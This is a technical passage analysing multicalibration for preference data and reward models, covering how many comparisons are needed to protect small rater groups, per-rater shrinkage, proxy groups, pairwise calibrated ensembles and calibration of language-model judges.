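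Random rounding reduces the number of comparisons needed. A model can round each score up or down to a neighbouring value, with probabilities that keep the average the same, so the group averages don't change. The values can be spaced so that most of the calibration errors cancel between neighbours. With *m* different values, the remaining error is about 1/*m*² instead of 1/*m*, so the model needs only about 1/√*e* values to reach an error of *e*. At 1/*e*² comparisons for each value, the total is 1/*e*^2.5.

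Calibrated multiaccuracy can miss errors in how strongly a group prefers a response. Suppose half the raters are religious, and the model predicts that 30% of raters will prefer the first response in half of each group's comparisons and 70% in the rest. The true shares are 20% and 80% for religious raters, and 40% and 60% for the others. The model is calibrated overall and has the right average in both groups, but it understates the strength of religious raters' preferences and overstates the strength of the others'.

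A developer using PRISM's scores might want to predict how much a group's members disagree as well as their average score, which takes more ratings. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that calibrating *k* linked quantities takes about 1/*e*^(*k*+2) comparisons or ratings. That is about 1/*e*⁴ for the mean and the mean absolute deviation, a measure of spread, and 1/*e*⁵ for the mean, variance and skewness. If we rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and set *e* to 0.05, these come to 160,000 and 3.2 million ratings, compared with 8,000 for the mean alone.

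The model has to predict the mean as well as the variance, because variance alone can be impossible to calibrate. Suppose every religious rater scores a response 20 and every other rater scores it 80. Raters within each group agree, so the model should predict a variance of zero for both groups. But across everyone who receives that prediction, scores vary widely. If the model also predicts the mean, the two groups receive different predictions, which removes the contradiction. Choices between two responses don't have this problem, since the probability of choosing response 1 also determines the variance.

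### What it costs to protect a small group

The weighted error makes small groups expensive to protect. If a developer wants an error of at most 0.05 inside a group with a mass of 0.1, such as the older religious raters, the weighted error must be at most 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. This is why *e* = 0.005 has been the main example. The number of comparisons depends heavily on what else the developer requires:

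| Requirement | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| This group's average is right to within 0.05, with four fixed cells | 1 / (0.05² × 0.1) | 4,000 |
| Weighted error of 0.005 for every group, with four fixed cells | 1 / 0.005² | 40,000 |
| Gap of 0.05 at any value predicted for at least 5% of this group | 1 / (0.05² × 0.1 × 0.05) | 80,000 |
| Weighted error of 0.005 for every group on a longer list | 1 / 0.005³ | 8 million |

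The 4,000 is easy to understand. The group needs 400 comparisons, and only one comparison in ten comes from its members.

This figure is not directly comparable with the 8 million, which provides a much stronger guarantee. A weighted error of 0.005 for every group requires predictions for the whole population to be calibrated to within 0.005, ten times more precisely than the developer wanted for the small group. The 8 million is also a worst-case figure that covers all possible data.

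The 80,000 is probably closer to what a developer needs. It comes from *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020), which bounds the number of comparisons needed for the errors measured in a sample to be close to the true ones. The paper measures the error within each group and band of predictions, without weighting it by the share of comparisons that fall there. If a group makes up 10% of comparisons and a band covers 5% of that group, the band contains one comparison in 200, so getting 400 comparisons in it requires 80,000 in total. The paper also proves a matching lower bound. But the result concerns only how accurately errors are measured, so every model the developer considers could still have large errors.

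PRISM has enough data to meet only the easiest of these requirements. *PEBS* drew 26,876 pairs from 1,391 of PRISM's raters, which is more than six times the 4,000 but only a third of the 80,000 and 0.3% of the 8 million.

### When one person makes many comparisons

All these bounds assume that the comparisons are independent, as if each came from a different person. In PRISM, each person supplied about 19 of the 26,876 pairs. If someone likes long answers or dislikes religious ones, their choices will tend to differ from the model's predictions in the same direction, so their nineteenth choice adds less information than their first.

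Suppose each rater makes *b* comparisons, and the model's errors on any two comparisons by the same rater have correlation ρ. Compared with independent comparisons, the variance of the average error is larger by a factor of

1 + (*b* − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of comparisons by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative. For PRISM, *b* is about 19.3. A group with a mass of 0.1 would have about 139 people and 2,688 pairs:

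| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective size, all pairs | Effective size, group | 95% margin for the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26,876 | 2,688 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 14,000 | 1,400 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 9,500 | 950 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 5,800 | 580 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 19.3 | 1,391 | 139 | 0.083 |

PRISM could therefore measure the average error for such a group fairly well unless the correlation is very high. Calibration at each predicted value is harder to measure. If the model's predictions for the group fall evenly into 20 bands, each band has only about 134 pairs. Repetition matters less within a band because each person contributes about one pair to it. But even if all the pairs are independent, the margin is 0.085.

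Asking the same people more questions helps only up to a point, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the 139 people could never provide more information than 1,390 independent comparisons would. A developer who needed more would have to recruit new raters.

The true correlation between a rater's choices is uncertain. In *PEBS*, fitting a separate adjustment for each person reduced the typical error in predicting PRISM scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, a 16% reduction in squared error. Part of that reduction comes from adjusting for people who give high or low scores to everything, which doesn't affect which response they prefer, so the correlation between choices could be lower. It could also be much higher for similar comparisons. A religious rater who wants a prayer in one reply about bereavement will probably want one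 in the next, so the problem is likely to be worse for groups that combine a rater attribute with a topic.

Extracting more pairs from the same scores doesn't help much either. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, PRISM's scores allow training on every pair of responses to a prompt. Someone who scores three responses 80, 60 and 40 supplies three pairs this way, but preferring the first to the second and the second to the third already implies preferring the first to the third. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) counts 29,347 usable scores from the first turns of 7,978 conversations, an average of fewer than four per conversation.

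An audit can account for raters who each contribute more than one comparison. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) looks for errors in a limited set of groups learned from separate data. It judges which errors are larger than chance would produce by using a wild cluster bootstrap, a simulation that randomly changes the signs or sizes of errors but treats related observations as a unit. For preference data, each unit could be one rater's comparisons. The audit checks just the average error in each group, so it is only a screening test for multicalibration.

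### Collecting labels where the model is wrong

Recruiting raters at random greatly increases the number of comparisons needed to protect a small group. If the developer can recruit directly from the group, it needs 400 comparisons, each from a different person, instead of 4,000 from the general population. Collecting 400 from each of the four cells would take 1,600 in total. The developer can then weight each comparison by its cell's share of the population to keep the overall average correct.

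This is harder when the developer doesn't know which groups the model misjudges. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes a method for identifying these groups while collecting the labels. A language model first rates every text, and some randomly chosen people rate a few of them. A second model learns to predict the language model's squared error from a rater's demographics. The method then collects more ratings from the kinds of people for whom the second model predicts large errors, and updates these predictions after each batch. It gives less weight to ratings that it was more likely to collect, so that oversampling a group doesn't bias the results.

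They tested this on ratings of how polite or offensive a text is, with a budget of 200 human ratings for each task. People aged 50 and over were the group that the language model, GPT-5.2, predicted worst. The table shows the average error in estimating a group's mean rating, in percentage points:

| Task | Ratings from people 50+, random | Ratings from people 50+, targeted | Error for 50+, random | Error for 50+, targeted | Average error across ages, random | Average error across ages, targeted |
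|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Targeting helped the oldest group slightly but made the estimates worse on average. The error in estimating offensiveness for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 points to 7.3. In simulations, targeting was most useful when the group made up less than 10% of the population and the language model's error rate was more than 20 points higher for that group. It also needed a budget large enough to label about a fifth of the data. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest extending the method to RLHF, but they estimated group averages and did not train a reward model.

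For multicalibration, squared error is also an unreliable guide to where more labels are needed. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that it can be high because a group's members disagree with each other, even if the model represents them well. The bereavement example shows how this could misdirect a developer:

| Raters | Squared error of the pooled model | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|
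| Neither | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| O only | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| R only | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.37 | 0.09 |

At first, the method would rightly favour the older religious raters, for whom the pooled prediction is worst. Once the model is correct for every cell, the method would collect the most labels from the R-only raters, because they are evenly split, even though there is no error left to fix. A developer who wants calibrated predictions should instead collect more labels from groups where the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome is large or still uncertain.

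## Which groups can be protected, and what if membership is unknown?

Multicalibration can protect any group a developer can list, as long as the developer has enough comparisons from its members and can identify which comparisons are theirs. Demographic groups account for only part of the disagreement between raters, and preference datasets rarely record raters' demographics in detail. Instead of relying on demographics, a developer could treat each rater as a group, guess who belongs to which group, or try to reproduce the overall split of opinion without using groups.

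### Do demographic groups capture who disagrees?

Which groups disagree depends on what they are rating. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 papers on disagreement between raters. Race, gender and politics often predict how people rate toxic or hateful text, but demographic attributes don't consistently explain disagreement in less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. In one study it cites, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

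*Who and What?* (2026) found something similar in D3CODE, a dataset of judgements about offensive language. It analysed two halves of the raters separately and looked for effects that appeared in both. The only rater characteristic with such an effect on its own was the weight raters gave to "care" in a questionnaire about moral intuitions. About 40% of the effects found in both halves were interactions between features of the text and characteristics of the rater. This supports the earlier suggestion to list groups that combine rater attributes with topics.

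There is less evidence about chatbot responses. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people chose between an AI response and a version revised to reduce problems such as unfairness, and preferred the revised version 66.8% of the time. Native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer it. But the study found no statistically significant evidence that language, location or experience affected the overall preference, so even a difference this large may be due to chance.

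### Disagreement that no grouping explains

If recorded attributes explain only some of the disagreement, unrecorded ones might explain the rest. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested this in *Are we chasing ghosts?* by searching all possible groups of raters, whatever their members might have in common.

They scored each comment's polarization from the histogram of its ratings, with 0 meaning a single peak and 1 meaning separate peaks of equal height. For each comment, they calculated the score within every possible group of at least three raters and took the lowest result. If that minimum was above zero, they called the comment's polarization inherent, meaning that no grouping, known or unknown, could explain it.

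They applied this to four datasets. Two of them, Kumar and Sap, contain online comments and posts, and five or six people rated each one for toxicity or hate speech. The other two come from DICES, in which about 70 or 120 people rated each chatbot conversation. DICES has too many possible groups to check them all, so they checked 1,000 random partitions of the raters. Inherent polarization was common in Kumar and Sap, where it sometimes reached the maximum of 1, but they found none in DICES.

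This result probably reflects the number of raters more than the nature of their disagreement. Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Any three of them include at least two whose ratings differ, and the lowest possible polarization score is 0.5. If a sixth person also answered 1, three raters would agree exactly and the inherent polarization would fall to zero. With 70 raters and only a few possible answers, at least three raters must give the same answer, so the inherent polarization is always zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the relevant group may exist in the population but be missing from the few people who rated a comment.

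Sorting people by the rating they gave a comment always produces groups that explain all the disagreement about it. But these groups are useless for protecting anyone, because they don't predict how the same people will rate the next comment.

The study doesn't estimate what share of the polarization known attributes explain. Instead, it gives each group an index that compares the average polarization among its members with the average in random groups of the same size:

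index = (polarization in the group − polarization in random groups) / (1 − polarization in random groups)

The index differed significantly from zero for at least one racial group in three of the four datasets, and for men and women in two. The largest value was 0.53, for transgender raters in Kumar, but it came from only 31 cases. For Black raters, the index was 0.21 in Kumar, 0.09 in one DICES dataset and −0.04 in the other.

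These signs are hard to interpret because the formula and the paper's explanation conflict. Under the formula, a positive index means that a group's members disagree with each other more than random raters do. According to the paper's explanation, a positive index means that the group disagrees with other groups, and a negative one means that its members disagree with each other. The results are therefore better evidence that race and gender matter than of how they matter.

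Estimates of polarization improved little beyond about 20 raters per comment. That is far fewer than DICES used, but more than most preference datasets have.

### How narrow should a group be?

A broad group can hide disagreement between its members, while a narrow one may have too little data. Suppose 100 people judge the bereavement comparison, in proportion to the group masses used earlier. The developer could predict the overall average for everyone, predict each cell's own average, or compromise by moving each cell's average part of the way toward the overall one. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each method:

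| Raters | Number | True share who prefer the secular answer | Error using the overall average | Error using the cell's average | Error using the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| O only | 20 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| R only | 20 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Both | 10 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

For the older religious raters, even an average of ten people is far better than the overall average. But for raters who are only older, the overall average is better, because their true share is so close to it that a separate estimate mostly adds noise. As a rough rule, a narrow group is worth estimating separately if its members differ from the wider group by more than the estimate's standard error.

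A developer doesn't know these differences in advance, which is the reason for the compromise. Statisticians call it partial pooling or shrinkage. The weight on a cell's own average is

weight = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

where τ² is the variance of the true shares between cells (0.046 here) and *V* is the sampling variance of the cell's average, which falls as the cell gets more data. Xu and Jurgens conclude that partial pooling is the most successful approach to modelling disagreement between raters.

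Shrinkage doesn't help every group. It increased the error for the older religious raters from 0.09 to 0.12 because it treats an extreme result from a small group as partly luck, whereas theirs reflected a real difference in views.

### Treating each rater as a group

The narrowest possible group is a single person. Treating each person as a group avoids having to decide which attributes matter. It would also cover people who often disagree with others, whom Lowmanstone and colleagues found hardest to predict, whatever their demographics.

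But multicalibration is ill-suited to groups this small. In PRISM, each rater supplied about 19 pairs, so the 95% margin of error for one person's average is about 0.22, and it grows when the pairs are divided by predicted value. Each person also has a group mass of only 0.0007, so a model could meet the previous section's target, a mass-weighted error of 0.005, and still be completely wrong about any one person. Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves, as they were about 25% of the time in a study cited by Xu and Jurgens.

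*PEBS* attempts something more modest. Its name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it adjusts a pooled reward model to how each person uses the rating scale. Someone who is generous might rarely score a response below 60, while someone else might use the whole range from 0 to 100. The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the model's score *r* into the rating they gave, so that rating = α*r* + β. The slope α measures how strongly the person's ratings respond to the model's score, and the offset β measures how generous they are.
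3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets truly vary between people, by taking the variance of the fitted values and subtracting the part due to sampling error.
4. Shrink each person's slope and offset toward the population average, using the weight formula above.

Shrinkage depends on how many ratings a person has given. In PRISM, the estimated variance of the offsets is 116, and the variance of individual ratings around the line is about 552. The sampling variance of an offset is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings, so for someone with 6 ratings, the weight on their own offset is 0.56. If they seem to be 20 points more generous than average, the method treats them as 11 points more generous. With 20 ratings, the weight rises to 0.81 and the adjustment to 16 points.

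The table shows how well different versions predicted ratings that the lines had not been fitted to, for 1,394 people in PRISM:

| Method | Typical error, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Giving people separate lines produced most of the improvement, and shrinkage added a little more. Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. With it, individual lines beat the common line once each person had given five ratings, rather than the roughly 20 needed without it. At around three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse than the common one. The overall improvement was 8.6%, but it fell to 5.9% in a stricter test that held out whole conversations. In the same test, P-GenRM, which assigns people to types learned from their behaviour, achieved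 8.1%. Such types may be a useful middle ground between demographic groups and individuals.

However, the adjustment almost never changes which response the model expects someone to prefer. For two responses with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the difference between a person's predicted ratings is

(α*r*₁ + β) − (α*r*₂ + β) = α(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

When comparing two responses for the same person, the offset in that person's line cancels, so the response with the higher score still wins if the slope is positive. Only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope after shrinkage. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with both the individual lines and the common line. The pooled base model's accuracy on people left out of its training data also stays at 64.00%, because the method has no ratings from which to fit lines for them.

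This is a serious limitation for minority raters. In the bereavement example, halving a religious rater's slope would lower the predicted chance that they prefer the secular answer from 63% to 57%, and a slope near zero would bring it close to 50%. Only a negative slope could lower it to the correct 10% for older religious raters. But a negative slope would also reverse all the model's other predictions for that person, so the model would predict that they prefer garbled answers to clear ones.

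The adjustment can still improve the probabilities. It reduced the average training penalty on held-out pairs by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. *PEBS* attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. That explanation is puzzling because offsets cancel when comparing two ratings by the same person, so any change in the probability should come from the slope. *PEBS* also reports that using the adjusted scores to relabel pairs and train a new model improved held-out accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is possible because the new model doesn't have to keep the old model's rankings.

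Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of the people, and the paper recommends a separate audit of minority raters. It also tested whether six attributes (age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English) could predict people's slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Demographics are therefore poor predictors of how people use the rating scale, but they may better predict which responses people prefer, which the slopes and offsets don't measure.

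### Guessing who belongs to a group

When a dataset doesn't record an attribute, a developer may be able to infer it from other information. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) studied what multicalibration can guarantee when group membership is inferred this way. They assume that the developer has a dataset with outcomes but no group labels. Someone else has a dataset with group labels but no outcomes, and uses it to train a proxy, a classifier that guesses who belongs to the group. The developer knows how often the proxy is wrong but not which people it misclassifies.

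Let *q* be the share of all cases that the proxy puts on the wrong side, and let MSE be the model's mean squared error. They prove that

error for the true group ≤ error for the proxy group + min(*q*, √(MSE × *q*))

Both errors are weighted by group mass, as before. The proof uses the fact that the true group and the proxy group differ only in the cases where the proxy is wrong. These cases make up a share *q* of the total, and each can add at most 1 to the error, which gives the first term in the brackets. The second term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is smaller if the model's squared error is below *q*. The pooled bereavement model has a squared error of 0.233, so for any proxy that is wrong less than 23% of the time, the extra allowance is *q*.

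The developer can calculate this ceiling without knowing anyone's true group. Bharti and colleagues also show that multicalibrating the model for the proxy groups can lower it. They tested this on decision trees, after hiding attributes that the datasets actually recorded:

| Prediction | Hidden attribute | Ceiling before correction | Ceiling after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, California | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
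| Public health insurance, California | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Two other X-ray models started with ceilings of 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them made little difference. None of the experiments involved preferences.

The guarantee can be uninformative for small groups. A group's weighted error can never exceed its mass, so a ceiling of 0.13 gives no information about a group that makes up 10% of cases. The developer would need to look at that group's own ceiling, and even this is uninformative if the proxy's error rate is as large as the group's mass. For example, a proxy that labelled nobody an older religious rater would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it would provide no protection for that group.

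A better proxy may still not help much. Suppose one flags 10% of raters as older and religious, but half of those it flags are neither, and it misses half of the real group. The developer then calibrates the model separately for flagged and unflagged raters. The average share among flagged raters is 45%, halfway between 10% for those who are older and religious and 80% for those who are neither, so the model predicts 45% for flagged raters and 65% for the rest. For older religious raters, the prediction is 35 percentage points too high if they were flagged and 55 points too high if they were not. Their average error falls only from 53 points to 45. The correction also makes the model worse for flagged raters who are neither older nor religious, because it lowers their prediction from 63% to 45% when the true share is 80%.

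Good proxies are hard to find for reward models because the text of a comparison reveals little about the person judging it. A proxy would have to use other information, such as the person's own prompts or past choices, which raises the privacy concerns discussed earlier. Bharti and colleagues also warn that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and they recommend using proxies only to assess and promote fairness.

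### Matching disagreement without groups

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither group labels nor rater identities. The developer trains a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, instead of a single one, and gives each model a weight. When two responses are compared, each model's weight counts toward the response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, each response's share of the total weight equals the share of raters who prefer it.

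An ensemble can reproduce splits among raters that a single reward model cannot. In the earlier example with secular, blended and religious answers, Bradley–Terry training was off by 0.18 on every pair. Two reward models, one for each of the raters' two rankings, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, would match the split on every pair exactly.

An ensemble with one reward model per rater would always be calibrated, assuming each rater has fixed preferences, but it would be far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small one can come close. If ε is the average squared gap between the ensemble's share and the raters' share, some ensemble of about

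1 / (4ε)

reward models achieves it. The proof imagines choosing *k* raters at random and giving each one's preferences an equal weight. If a share *p* of all raters prefer response 1, the share in this sample has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Since random samples achieve this on average, at least one sample must do so. For a typical gap of 0.1, ε is 0.01, so 25 reward models are enough, however many raters there are.

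The theorem shows that a good ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard, even for a single prompt where the share of raters who prefer each response is known for every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that adds reward models one at a time. They train the first to match the share of raters who chose each response, train each new one on the errors left by the ensemble so far, and then recalculate all the weights. This requires several raters per comparison, because a single vote reveals almost nothing about the split.

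They trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, each with eight billion parameters, on four datasets. Three datasets contained human judgements and averaged 3.5 to 7.6 raters per comparison, and the fourth used scores from other models. In many cases, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in an ensemble also ranked new responses differently from each other.

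The comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage because it had to give all its votes to one response. If 63% of raters prefer the secular answer, such a model predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.137. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 63% for that pair and have no error. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble can represent disagreement better than a majority vote, but it doesn't show that the ensemble's probabilities are more accurate than those of a pooled reward model.

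### What pairwise calibration cannot promise a named group

Pairwise calibration matches the population's overall split on each comparison, but pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of views behind that split, as the first section explained.

The earlier example with two comparisons shows why this matters. Overall, 60% of raters prefer the secular answer to the bereaved user, and 60% prefer scripture to a poem for the wedding reading. Either of these ensembles is perfectly calibrated:

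| Reward model prefers | Weight in ensemble A | Weight in ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Secular answer and scripture | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Religious answer and poem | 0.4 | 0 |
| Religious answer and scripture | 0 | 0.4 |
| Secular answer and poem | 0 | 0.4 |

Among religious raters, 75% prefer the religious answer and 95% prefer scripture, so at least 70% must prefer both. Ensemble A has no reward model with that combination of preferences. If the developer trained one policy on each reward model and let users choose between them, most religious users would have no policy that suited them. Ensemble B has a reward model with this combination, but the training data gives no reason to prefer B to A.

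Sampling a policy at random for each request, which Halpern and colleagues also suggest, would not solve the problem, because every user would get answers in the proportions that the whole population prefers. A religious user would get the secular answer 60% of the time, even though only 25% of religious raters prefer it.

Removing extreme views could also harm a small group. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop the reward models that disagree most with the rest of the ensemble without losing much calibration. Dropping up to 10% of the total weight changes the predicted share for any pair by at most 0.1. This could keep dangerous preferences out of the ensemble, but it could also remove the only reward model that represents older religious raters, who make up 10% of the population in the four-cell example. The calibration score would barely change, so the developer would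 need some comparisons labelled with age and religion to notice the loss.

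## Has multicalibration improved preference prediction in experiments?

Multicalibration has improved predictions of which response people prefer, but only for groups defined by features of the prompts and responses, such as comparisons where one response is longer. No one seems to have run an experiment that multicalibrates a reward model for overlapping groups of raters.

### Correcting a language model judge

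The most direct evidence comes from *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, the October 2026 paper on language models used as judges in place of human raters. Given a prompt and two responses, such a judge estimates the probability that people will prefer the first. The paper's method, CaLLM, uses human preference labels to correct these estimates without changing the judge itself. The groups used in the correction reflect three known biases: judges can favour a response for its position, its length, or because it comes from the judge's own model family.

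The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. For each comparison, CaLLM converts both responses into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text. It subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. A correction algorithm called MCGrad takes these numbers and the judge's confidence, and learns from the human labels where the confidence is too high or too low. In the basic version, the algorithm gets no information about the groups.

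The researchers used five datasets. They divided each into five parts, keeping comparisons with the same prompt in the same part, and tested the correction on each part after fitting it on the other four. The baselines were the judge's raw confidence and four existing corrections. The first correction runs the judge twice, with the responses in both orders, and averages the results. The second interleaves the two responses in a single prompt. The third learns an adjustment that removes the preference for a position, and the fourth estimates what the judge would have predicted if both responses were equally long.

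The labels differ across datasets. In two of them, users voted on responses to their own prompts. RewardBench labels mark which response is correct. For MT-Bench, the researchers kept only the majority choice from experts' votes, which removed minority preferences before the correction began.

### How MCGrad works

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, introduced the correction algorithm, which they developed at Meta and presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026. It is a form of the multicalibration boosting described earlier, but the developer lists attributes instead of groups. The algorithm has four steps:

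1. Set aside some labelled cases for validation.
2. Train small decision trees to correct the current predictions, using the attributes and the current prediction as inputs.
3. Multiply all the scores by a constant, usually close to 1, that improves the fit.
4. Repeat until the average penalty on the validation cases stops falling, then retrain on all the data with that number of rounds.

The trees take the current prediction as an input, so they can isolate cases such as older religious raters with predictions between 0.6 and 0.7. Training pushes the average error among these cases toward zero. But the correction also changes their predictions, which can create new errors elsewhere, so one round is often not enough. In tests on 11 datasets, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of them when training stopped after one round.

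If the predictions converge, they are multicalibrated for every group the trees can describe. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove a more general result for this style of boosting in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. If the learner can shift a group's predictions within a chosen range of values, and no such shift would reduce the squared error by much, the predictions are approximately multicalibrated after a single rounding at the end. Rounding only once doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed, because a learner flexible enough to make these shifts needs more data itself.

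MCGrad's safeguards against overfitting could leave prediction errors for small groups uncorrected. The stopping rule uses the average penalty over all cases, so the algorithm may stop while a small group's predictions are still wrong. The default settings also require at least 160 cases at the end of each branch of a tree, so no branch can isolate a smaller set.

### Why an unnamed group can still be protected

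CaLLM's main theorem limits the judge's bias on a group that nobody has described to the algorithm. The limit depends on the representation, which here means the compressed embeddings and the judge's confidence. Within a band of confidence, let *P* be the share of all comparisons in the band and *m* the share that are in both the band and the group. Then

bias ≤ [ατ + *P*(λφ + ψχ)] / *m*

and the group's overall bias is at most the largest such value over all bands. The first term, ατ, is the calibration error that the algorithm tolerates. The other four symbols measure the following:

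| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| λ | The part of the judge's error that the representation cannot predict |
| φ | The part of group membership that the representation cannot predict |
| ψ | The mismatch between the predictable part of group membership and a pattern that the algorithm checks |
| χ | The predictable error that may remain after correction |

These quantities appear in pairs, so a pair contributes little if either quantity is small. Suppose a judge is overconfident about long responses because they tend to contain lists. If the embeddings show which responses contain lists, the algorithm can correct the error without knowing which responses are long.

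Naming the group means adding group membership to the representation, which makes both φ and ψ zero and shrinks the bound to ατ / *m*. The paper also proves that the λφ term is unavoidable in general when the group is unnamed.

The pooled model in the bereavement example shows why this matters for raters, whom the text doesn't identify. For the older religious raters, λ is 0.21, φ is 0.30 and *m* is 0.1. Even with no other error, the theorem allows a bias of up to 0.64. The actual bias is 0.53, and better embeddings of the responses would not reduce it.

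Dividing by *m* also weakens the guarantee for rare groups. The CaLLM paper cautions that errors in these groups are harder to estimate and the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

A second theorem explains when the correction makes the judge more accurate. Accuracy can change only where the correction reverses the judge's pick. If the corrected probability for the new pick is 0.7, and that probability is right, the new pick is correct 70% of the time and the old one 30%, a gain of 40 percentage points on those comparisons. In general, if *q* is the corrected probability of response 1,

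rise in accuracy ≥ (share of picks reversed) × (average of |2*q* − 1| over reversed picks) − allowance for remaining calibration error

The result requires calibration both among the comparisons where the judge originally picked response 1 and among those where it picked response 2. In the bereavement example, correcting the pooled model reverses the pick only for older religious raters, who are a tenth of the total and have a corrected probability of 0.1 of preferring the original pick. Reversing it raises accuracy for this group from 10% to 90%, so overall accuracy rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which matches the rise from 63% to 71% in the first section.

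### What CaLLM achieved

To measure a group's error, the researchers sorted its comparisons by confidence, added up the differences between outcomes and predictions, and found the range of confidence where the total error was largest. For each bias, they reported the worst group's error as a percentage relative to prevalence, so it isn't comparable with the mass-weighted errors used earlier.

Compared with the judge's raw confidence, the median error across datasets fell by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, by about 4.6 percentage points on average. The table also includes Platt scaling, a simple recalibration that multiplies every score by one constant and adds another:

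| Dataset | Comparisons | Position error, raw | Position error, Platt | Position error, CaLLM | Length error, raw | Length error, Platt | Length error, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,900 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 22.5 | 18.6 | 5.6 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
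| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 13.5 |

CaLLM had a lower error than all five baselines in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias. (PKU-SafeRLHF has no figure for model family.) The three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets. Naming the groups lowered the error in all 14 cases, and cut the length error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 5.6 to 2.8. Results were similar with a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

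MT-Bench is too small to show whether much bias remains. Each test used only about 142 comparisons, so sampling noise alone could produce errors that look large. The remaining errors were between 2.0 and 2.2 in units of sampling noise. Tax and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated model would average about 1.6 on this scale for a single group, and the worst of several groups would tend to be higher.

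### How much could simple recalibration achieve?

Platt scaling, which doesn't look for groups, achieved much of the improvement. On the three largest datasets, it achieved 74% to 96% of CaLLM's reduction in position error. For model family, it achieved 90% of CaLLM's reduction on ArenaExpl and 97% on PPE. For length, it achieved only 23% to 57%.

The raw judge's results suggest an explanation. On ArenaExpl and PPE, its position and family errors match to two decimal places, and both equal its error on a separate collection of 1,000 groups generated from the embeddings. Different groups would be unlikely to produce the same figure, so the worst "group" was probably the whole dataset each time. If so, the figures mostly measured the judge's general overconfidence, which a single adjustment for everyone can fix.

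The same explanation may apply to one of the paper's more surprising results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the representation predicted the position groups no better than chance, yet CaLLM reduced the position error by more than three-quarters. The researchers think this happened because the representation captured the pattern of errors, as their theorem allows. But that pattern may largely have been overconfidence on all comparisons.

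Simple recalibration always gives the same new prediction to any two cases that had the same old one. The pooled model predicts 0.63 for every rater, so recalibrating it could not separate the older religious raters from anyone else.

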